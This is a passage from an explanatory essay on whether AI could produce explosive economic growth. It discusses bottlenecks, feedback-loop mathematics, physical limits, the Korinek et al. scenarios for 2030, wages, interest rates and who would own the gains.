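Regulation can cause the same problem. If the law allows only licensed doctors to prescribe drugs, the number of doctors limits prescriptions however good AI becomes at diagnosis. Erdil and Besiroglu found that regulation does not decisively rule out explosive growth. To hold growth down for decades, rules would have to protect human work in essential tasks, and most large economies would have to keep them even as any country without them pulled ahead. Rules could much more easily delay growth by five or ten years, which would matter for a prediction about the next 15.

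#### Spending on what AI automates

Even complete automation of some industries might not raise GDP growth for long. GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth rates of different products, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose AI makes the output of some industries grow by 20 percent a year while everything else grows by 1 percent. If people spend 60 percent of their money on the fast-growing industries' products, GDP grows by about 12 percent a year. If those products become so cheap that people spend only 30 percent of their money on them, GDP growth falls below 7 percent, even though output in those industries is still growing by 20 percent.

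The money would go to products that still need human work or scarce materials. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might do for decades, including teaching kindergarten, calming a patient with dementia at night and playing professional sport. Sport isn't a weak link in production, since steel mills would keep working without professional footballers. But it still slows measured GDP growth if people spend a larger share of their rising incomes on watching football and football can't improve much.

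In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle similarly complains that most studies of AI calculate how much it will raise productivity, and few ask what people will use it for. One use could be inventing new products. If people want a new product badly enough, they will spend money on it instead of on human services, at least for a while. But the share of income that goes to computers has fallen despite decades of invention, which suggests that new uses don't always keep up.

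#### Customers and investment

As Korinek argued, an economy can in principle keep growing on orders from one machine-run business to another. The third assumption is that companies would invest enough to sustain this growth. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests one way this assumption could fail. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, so consumers buy a smaller share. Companies that develop AI may then earn too little from the shrinking consumer market to justify further innovation.

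The amount people save could matter just as much. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which automation produces either of those growth rates, depending on how saving responds. The AI investment boom is some evidence that saving would respond in the way the higher rate requires, although much of the money is borrowed.

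#### Cyber attacks

Weak links also make an economy easier to damage, because breaking one essential part can stop everything that depends on it. Charles Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system. But only very destructive or repeated attacks could rule out fast growth. An economy that would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year would still grow by about 9 percent if attacks destroyed 5 percent of its output every year. A single attack would lower output for a time, and growth could then resume. Fear of attacks might do more harm if it made banks and power companies refuse to connect AI to their systems.

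#### Automated research

The fifth assumption is less essential than Moll and Imas suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that copying cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth without new technology. Automated research would help mainly by making those workers cheaper or extending what they can do.

The assumptions also depend on one another. AI that could automate work throughout the economy would probably also be good at research, and investors would have a strong reason to pay for it. The chance that all the assumptions hold is therefore probably higher than if they were independent, in which case five assumptions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time. The list is still useful, because most models of explosive growth assume that customers and investment will be there.

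#### A bet on growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet made in August on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't, and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't be enough.

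At these odds, the optimists would make money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent. The bet doesn't show exactly what either side believes, though, because a dollar may be worth much less to the optimists if growth has made everyone far richer.

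## The path growth would take and where it would end

A single year of growth above 15 percent would settle the bet, but growth could then stay at its new rate, keep speeding up, or stop as soon as the economy ran into some limit. These paths can look almost the same for the first few years.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

Many models of a closed loop reduce to one equation, in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

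dA/dt = k A^p

A is the level of technology or AI capability, k is a constant, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. Ord calls this exponent r, which is easy to confuse with the returns to research. For AI that improves its own software, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when the returns to research are above 1.

As with the returns to research, the percentage growth rate falls if p is below 1 and stays constant if p is 1. If p is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is 1/(k(p − 1)) years away if A starts at 1. With an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, that date is 10 years away if p is 2 and 100 years away if p is 1.1.

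In this equation, growth that outruns every exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that other equations behave differently. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A:

dA/dt = k A log A

The growth rate then rises by the same amount every time A doubles, so successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. In Kremer's model of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total time is finite.

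The same reasoning gives a general test for a singularity. If dA/dt = f(A), each small gain dA takes time dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level of A to infinity gives the date of the singularity, t* = ∫ dA / f(A). If the total is infinite, there is no singularity.

In every row of the table, A starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent a year at first. The third row uses 1 + log A because log A alone would be zero at the start.

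| Growth rate | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as A rises (p = 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Stays the same (p = 1) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Rises with the logarithm of A | 1.9 | 4.3 | about 600 | about 190 million |
| Rises in proportion to A (p = 2) | 2 | 10 | Infinite at year 10 | |

Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is approaching. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never reach infinity.

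The logarithmic rule could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared their results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this rule to p above 1 because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But the rule covers a narrow case, and growth could stop following it if ideas got even a little harder to find.

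Some measures can reach infinity through an ordinary improvement. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and then none. The number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the success rate has only risen from 99 to 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be bad at other things.

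### Loops that turn in steps

These equations assume that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a better training method helps only after somebody has trained a model with it. Ord argues that the generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes, matters more than how much each turn achieves.

If p is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1, continuous improvement takes A to infinity after one year. If the loop instead turns once a year, adding A² to A each time, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. After ten years A has 209 digits, but it is still finite because each of the ten turns added a finite amount.

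Ord's theorem gives the two conditions that such a loop must meet to reach a singularity:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up without limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. All the turns together take about 100 years, and A reaches infinity at the end.

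Von Foerster's equation for world population, which reached infinity in November 2026, eventually required impossibly short generations, with the population doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes. The curve implied a doubling time of five years in 2016 and of only six months in late 2025, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026).

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the curve was fairly accurate until about 1993, then failed because people were choosing to have fewer children. Kremer rightly took the exact day as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population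 within bounds.

### Solomonoff's example with and without a minimum

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that began modern AI research, was one of the first people to model an AI feedback loop. In Ord's simplified version of the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

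Now suppose that no turn can take less than three months, but each still doubles the speed.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | | 512 times |
| 10 years | | 537 million times |

The minimum doubling time makes no difference for the first three years and nine months. After that, growth becomes exponential, at 16-fold a year, instead of reaching a singularity. This is still much faster than the initial rate of one doubling every two years, which would make computers only 32 times as fast after ten years.

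Each turn might also achieve more than a doubling, since faster researchers can do more work in three months. Growth would then keep speeding up, though it would never become infinite. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), using a separate model, finds a limit to how much extra research effort can help. In the model, if each improvement leads to R times as much further improvement after a fixed delay, the effect can't grow faster than a continuous rate of ln R divided by the delay. With R at 2 and a delay of three months, the maximum is again 16-fold a year, however many chips or researchers a company adds.

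Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), was continuous, so it had no minimum. It assumed that the price of computing was halving every four years and would fall faster as AI joined the computer scientists. If people spent enough each year to match the whole human computer science community at starting prices, the equation reached infinity after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it took 21.5 years. Such a large difference in spending has suspiciously little effect. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally and expected a gain of at least 100-fold.

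### What sets the minimum

In Ord's examples, a loop's generation time ranges from seconds for redesigning a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) to months for improving pretraining and decades for replacing the most advanced machines that print chips. The fast loops don't achieve much alone. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold, for example, soon runs out of improvements because the model inside stays the same.

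Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the delay caused by retraining, when training a leading model took about three months. It argues that AI companies can use better algorithms to shorten training. If an improvement halves the computing a model needs, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one. Forethought guesses that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

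The delay from retraining matters more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software takes 5 months to reach infinity without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months if it lasts 30. AI could also improve between training runs through better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which these simulations leave out.

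Halving a 100-day training run seven times would bring it below one day, if the company could split the work among enough chips. By then, experiments and safety tests might well take longer than training. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. This doesn't conflict with Forethought's main result, because an acceleration can begin and continue for a long time before training time reaches that minimum.

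Chip making and construction are harder to speed up. A factory has to build a chip layer by layer, and starting ten new factories at once doesn't finish the first one any sooner. A chip factory takes two years to build with present methods, but robots could shorten that by working around the clock with parts made in advance.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, estimates that robots and the factories that make them could at first double in about a year with current technology. Much faster copying is physically possible, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The essay therefore suggests days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that robots might eventually reach. However, rats find their food ready to eat, whereas robots would have to mine and refine their own materials. The essay also extrapolates from how costs have fallen in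 other industries, but its most aggressive case has robots doubling in less than a second, which is a good reason not to extrapolate those trends very far.

### Limits on the size of the economy

Even growth that never reaches infinity has to stop if it depends on matter and energy. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that at an ordinary growth rate of 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

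Faster growth would reach this limit much sooner. Growth of 30 percent a year would take a little over 600 years. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

Karnofsky argues in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that growth couldn't continue at 2 percent a year indefinitely, even if value can increase without using more atoms, as when a better song needs no more material than a worse one. He makes very generous assumptions. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who has a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this hardly affects the argument.) After another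 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove such growth impossible. But it makes steady growth look less like a natural default, since the trend is only a couple of centuries old and almost certainly can't last another 10,000 years. The alternatives he names are stagnation, explosive growth and collapse. The arithmetic doesn't help us choose between them, and we can learn very little about this century from a limit 8,200 years away.

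### Limits on energy and computing

Energy sets an earlier limit. Energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years, according to an analysis that Karnofsky cites. Waste heat would become a problem on Earth long before then, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. If nuclear or fusion power supplied another six doublings, the waste heat would be about 1 percent of what Earth absorbs from sunlight, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.7 degrees. Two more doublings would warm it by nearly 3 degrees. Those eight doublings would take about 240 years at 2.3 percent a year, but only eight years in an industrial boom that doubled energy use every year.

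Solar power largely avoids this problem, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, or between 11 and 12 doublings. They also estimate how much further computing could grow and improve. The table converts their factors of ten into doublings.

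| Source of growth | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | 10^13 times | 43 |
| More efficient chips | 10^6 times | 20 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 10^5 times | 17 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | A further 10^9 times | 30 |
| Total | 10^33 times | 110 |

The estimate for chips has the firmest basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At that limit, chips could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. However, current chip technology allows only the first 200-fold improvement, and the rest would need inventions that nobody has made. Computers that avoided erasing information could in principle go beyond the limit.

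The estimate for software is much less certain. It starts by comparing the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning with an early guess of 10^29 for training GPT-6, a ratio of 10^5. Davidson and colleagues then multiply this ratio by between 10^4 and 10^12 to account for possible improvements on the brain. This gives a range of 10^9 to 10^17, an uncertainty of about 27 doublings from software alone.

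Materials may be less of a constraint than energy. *The industrial explosion* points out that human bodies consist mostly of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so capable machines need not depend on rare ones. That shows what is ultimately possible, but the first generations of robots will need copper and rare metals, and new mines can be slow to open.

Spreading into space would allow further growth, but not exponential growth for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 150 years of spreading at the speed of light, that volume would be growing by 2 percent a year, and after 1,500 years by 0.2 percent. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

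### How much could happen before growth stopped

World output has doubled only five or six times since 1900. Ten more doublings would make the economy about 1,000 times as large, a far bigger change than the twentieth century brought, and would still leave it far below Karnofsky's limit. Computing has even more room to grow. Davidson and colleagues think 80 doublings are possible with energy captured on Earth, which would take about 20 years at one doubling every three months.

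A minimum generation time might barely delay the point at which growth reaches its limit. *The industrial explosion* estimates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, or about 12,000 for each person alive. This is 30 doublings from the 100,000 or so that companies had built when it was written. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is within the essay's range. The robots would then reach their limit after about six years. If they could never double faster than rats, they would take less than two years longer. Both timelines are far too optimistic as forecasts because they assume that mines, factories and power stations keep up.

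Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. AI first improves at the pace of human research. Progress then accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round of self-improvement. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a very fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. A hyperbola might describe the second phase well, even though growth never reaches the hyperbola's singularity.

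Growth could also level off far below the physical limits. Training data might lack the information that AI needs for some skills, or neural networks might reach their best possible performance while much better methods remained undiscovered. In Burtsev's model, if an approach to AI research has only a finite amount left to discover, its progress eventually stops amplifying itself, although a scientific breakthrough could start the process again. People might also choose to stop growth. Von Foerster's equation failed before the world population reached 6 billion, less than one doubling after its publication, though neither food nor space had run out.

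## What would happen to output, wages and ownership

Forecasts of American economic growth over the next decade range from less than 2 percent a year to 30 percent or more. Official forecasts are the lowest, with the Congressional Budget Office expecting 1.7 percent a year in the long run and the Federal Reserve's highest forecast at about 2.4 percent, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese report on a discussion at Harvard.

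The highest growth forecasts come from people who work in AI, and Moll and Imas list several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a widely read essay that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings in ten years would need only about 15 percent.

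Forecasts based on current uses of AI fall in between. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard that the time people save with current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, the total would be nearly 4 percent. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

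Some of the bolder forecasts rest on weak arithmetic. The investor Cathie Wood predicted double-digit growth because AI systems were processing 25 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text they read and write) as a year earlier. 虎嗅网's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) reports that her company, ARK Invest, assumes productivity growth of 5 to 7 percent and labour force growth of about 1 percent. These add up to growth of 6 to 8 percent, which would be extraordinary but is lower than Wood predicted.

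Academic economists tend to be more cautious. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* survey of American and European economists, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said that higher growth depends on many factors, including how governments respond. Kenneth Judd of Stanford saw the potential but thought GDP per person would also vary more, which could lead to policies that slow progress.

### Three scenarios for 2030

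Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model that can produce almost this whole range of forecasts. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, and one of them is Charles Jones, who has argued that weak links will slow growth. The model covers the United States up to 2030 and works as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do, or help with, more of the tasks in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work.
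2. Firms use AI for some of those tasks, which makes them cheaper.
3. Where AI works alone, the pay for the task goes to the owners of machines and software. Where it helps a worker, the worker keeps the task.
4. Workers who lose their jobs look for others, mostly in occupations that AI doesn't affect, such as construction. The search takes time, so unemployment rises.
5. Capital earns more, so people gradually supply more of it.

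The three scenarios differ mainly in how far and how fast the first three steps go. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
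| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The productivity gain is roughly the product of four numbers. In the substantial scenario, labour's share of income is 0.6, AI can do or help with 0.3 of the tasks, firms use it 0.4 of the time, and the saving per task is 0.45 in logarithms (the 57 percent in the table). Their product is 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than 8 percent because the capital stock also grows by 14 percent.

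Very little of this growth comes from AI producing ideas. Research in the model gets a fixed share of GDP, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce an explosion. The 15 percent growth comes from firms handing a large amount of existing work to AI within a few years, and it would fade once they had done so unless research or robots became the source of growth.

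In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 30 percent of the work that people did before (half of the tasks, 60 percent of the time). Potlogea and Ho found that growth in GATE, Epoch AI's model, may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. The two models therefore give roughly similar results for automation on that scale. It is less clear whether that much automation could happen by 2030. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI's share of the work was 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach 30 percent by then. In the modest scenario, it grows by about a third a year.

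Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. In the model, the median answers lead to growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and a quarter of respondents gave answers that lead to growth of 10 percent or more. This shows that some people outside AI companies also hold views consistent with rapid growth, but the public has no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

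In the extreme scenario, the optimists would win the public bet on 15 percent growth in American output per person, and they would win it in early 2030, almost four years before the deadline. The scenario's 15.4 percent growth rate for output is continuously compounded, which equals 16.7 percent over a full year, or about 16 percent per person. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* counts only humans as population, so AI workers would raise output per person without adding to the population.

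EconoTimes reported in November that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, twice the August amounts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has joined the optimists, and Robin Hanson has joined Moll. Hanson once calculated that another jump like the farming and industrial revolutions would make the economy double within weeks, but he could expect such a jump eventually without expecting it by 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also sides with Moll, though it calls the disagreement genuine.

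### What the figures show so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1 percent forecasters had expected. In September, unemployment was 4.1 percent and productivity growth had not noticeably increased. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who saw "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth."

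AI's effect on spending is much easier to see. Capital spending related to AI contributed 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to figures EconoTimes cites. That number measures spending on building AI rather than what AI produces, and the true contribution was smaller if it doesn't subtract imported chips.

The absence of a productivity boom is weak evidence against the faster scenarios, because the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. If firms use AI for 1.4 percent of tasks and save as much on each as Korinek and colleagues assume, AI has raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

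McCrory adds that companies have to pay to reorganise their data and their work before they gain anything. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the productivity figures won't show the boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. This can't be the whole explanation, because a company that produces the same output with fewer people is also more productive.

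### What GDP leaves out

GDP might not capture all of the change even if AI became very productive, because statisticians weight goods by their prices, and a good that becomes almost free adds little to the total.

Suppose lawyers write a million wills a year for $1,000 each, and the rest of the economy produces $100 billion worth of goods. AI then writes wills for $1, ten million people get one, and nothing else changes. Output has grown by 8.9 percent measured at the old prices, but by less than 0.01 percent at the new ones. The official American measure takes a kind of average of the two, which gives 4.4 percent. If the number of wills doubles the next year, that adds only about 0.01 percent to output, because wills are now such a small share of spending.

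Even the 4.4 percent depends on statisticians treating a will written by AI as the same product as one written by a lawyer. If they treat it as a different product, they may record only the drop in spending on lawyers. And if people use AI at home to do something they would never have paid for, GDP leaves out most of the benefit.

A sector can become far more productive while shrinking as a share of the economy. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Benjamin Jones, who points out that one farmer with a combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. AI may be following the same path much faster. Import AI describes an estimate that the American AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the economy, and was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting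 for quality improvements. Growth at that rate would have added some 20 percentage points to GDP growth at start-of-year prices. Official figures show no such increase, partly because they count less of the improvement in quality, and partly because firms buy AI to make other things, so it enters GDP only through what they sell.

Someone who gets a legal will drafted for free is better off, but GDP leaves out that gain, so it may understate how much living standards improve. The omission matters less for the feedback loop, because a will given away brings in no money to buy chips.

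### How wages could rise and then fall

If an AI system does an hour of someone's work for $5, that person can't charge more than $5 for the same result. The cost of AI therefore caps the wage for any task it can do equally well. Pay for tasks that only people can do may rise, because a richer economy needs more of that work and the number of people hasn't changed. But workers who lose their old tasks will compete for the remaining ones, which pulls wages down.

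The following example shows these forces working against one another. An economy has 60 workers and enough machines to do the work of 40 more. Machines do 40 percent of the tasks, and tasks substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then:

output = 1 / (a²/M + (1−a)²/L)

Here a is the share of tasks that machines do, M is the number of workers the machines are equivalent to, and L is the number of people. With a at 0.4, M at 40 and L at 60, output is 100. The wage is what one more worker would add to output, which is 1. Now suppose people build ten times as many machines, which then gradually become able to do more tasks.

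| | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 60% |
| Ten times the machines, same tasks | 156 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Machines do 60% of tasks | 280 | 3.5 | 75% |
| Machines do 80% of tasks | 441 | 2.2 | 29% |
| Machines can do every task | 460 | 1 | 13% |

Wages more than triple while people are still the bottleneck, then fall back to their starting level, even though output is 4.6 times as high as it was at the start. In the last row, an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine, and building more machines no longer raises wages.

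Wages depend as much on the number of machines as on what the machines can do. If people had only doubled the number of machines, the wage would have risen to 1.56 when machines did 40 percent of tasks, then fallen to 1.10 when they did 55 percent. In a 2024 paper, "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI", Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this race between automating tasks and building machines by sorting tasks by complexity. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces the supply of capital. Anthropic cites the paper in its policy proposals for a scenario in which output doubles but wages collapse.

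"We Won't Be Missed", a 2025 paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, considers what happens after AI can do all economically valuable work. Machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and people may keep some of the others. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to do a person's work. Workers' share of income approaches zero because the amount of computing keeps growing.

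That limit could mean poverty or a comfortable living. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that in 2023 the hardware needed to match one person cost $15,000, or $150,000 if the brain does ten times as much calculation. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year and investors want a 10 percent return, renting that hardware costs $6,000 or $60,000 a year, plus electricity. The limit falls as chips get cheaper, unless other uses for computing become valuable enough to keep the price up. It doesn't apply to work that customers want a human to do.

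Long before that limit, averages can hide large differences between workers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, even though cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less. Employers are slow to cut pay, which partly protects workers who keep their jobs but leaves more people unemployed. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be out of work.

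The average wage also depends on how readily people supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what users pay to rent it. If capital grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher.

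Workers do worst when AI replaces them but saves little money. In one version of the model, almost all AI use replaces workers, AI creates no new tasks for people, and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but workers lose income equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

### Interest rates and saving

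Fast growth should raise interest rates because companies want to borrow more to build chips and data centres, and people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. In a standard formula, the interest rate is a reward for patience plus a multiple of the growth rate of consumption. If the reward is 1 percent and the multiple is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent when consumption grows at 2 percent, and 16 percent when it grows at 15 percent.

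The return to capital in the extreme scenario rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks a link between growth and the return to capital, and that adding one could raise the return substantially.

Such high interest rates would hurt long-lived investments more than short-lived ones. A chip that loses 30 percent of its value a year has to earn about 33 percent of its price each year at an interest rate of 3 percent, and 46 percent at a rate of 16 percent. A power station that lasts 40 years has to earn about 4 percent of its price each year at the lower rate and 16 percent at the higher one, nearly four times as much. Expensive borrowing could therefore slow the growth of the electricity supply long before it stopped companies from buying chips. High rates would also reduce the value of long-term bonds that people already owned. A bond that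 pays $3 a year forever is worth $100 when the interest rate is 3 percent and about $19 when it is 16 percent.

How much more people would save at such rates is uncertain, and growth itself could depend on it, as in Fernández-Villaverde's model.

### Who would own the gains

Tabarrok (2026) emphasises in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that labour income need not fall when labour's share does. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, which is almost exactly what they would have had without AI. If their share fell to 30 percent, GDP would have to double to keep their income the same, and at 6 percent it would have to grow tenfold.

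That is somewhat reassuring about poverty, but much less so about inequality. In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive essentially the whole gain, and their income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Cognitive workers as a group, including those without jobs, earn 31 percent less, and other workers gain about as much in total as cognitive workers lose.

Economists disagree about whether inequality would then keep growing. Until now, wealthy people who built more machines also raised wages, because the machines needed people to work with them, as in the second row of the wage example. Once machines can do everything, further investment benefits only their owners, and the families that save the most grow steadily richer than the rest. But competition could drive down AI companies' profits, governments could tax wealth, and pension funds could spread ownership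 widely. Today's investors may also not get their money back. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify technology companies' $1 trillion investment in AI.

Access to AI could also divide workers. McCrory reports that the people who use it most are already skilled and well paid. Anthropic found that when models negotiated with each other, stronger ones systematically got better terms, and that people didn't notice.

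The gains would be large enough to compensate those who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, giving cognitive workers about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore their income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no government has ever responded to technological change with transfers on that scale.

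Public ownership of capital could pay for the transfer. At a return of 8.3 percent, a fund would need to be worth about 108 percent of GDP to pay out 9 percent of GDP each year. Capital in the extreme scenario is worth a little over four times GDP, so the fund would need to own about a quarter of it, and more if it reinvested part of its income to keep up with growth. Governments could buy the stake gradually or receive shares from AI companies. "Universal basic capital", which Korinek and colleagues mention as an option, would give the shares to individuals instead. A fund would be much cheaper to set up before AI companies rose in value, but taxpayers would lose money if the expected boom didn't happen.

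Other proposals redistribute income without changing ownership. McCrory suggests taxing consumption more, since most governments rely heavily on taxing labour, and describes a tax on tokens as something like a carbon tax on excessive automation. Where the cost of AI caps wages, a 20 percent token tax would raise the cap from $5 to $6. The tax would also make AI more expensive for research and for tasks that people would not have done, so it would slow growth more than a tax on consumption. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic's policy framework depends on better economic statistics and on unemployment insurance that pays out faster. Faster payments would help people between jobs, but not those whose skills have permanently lost their value.

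### Gains between countries

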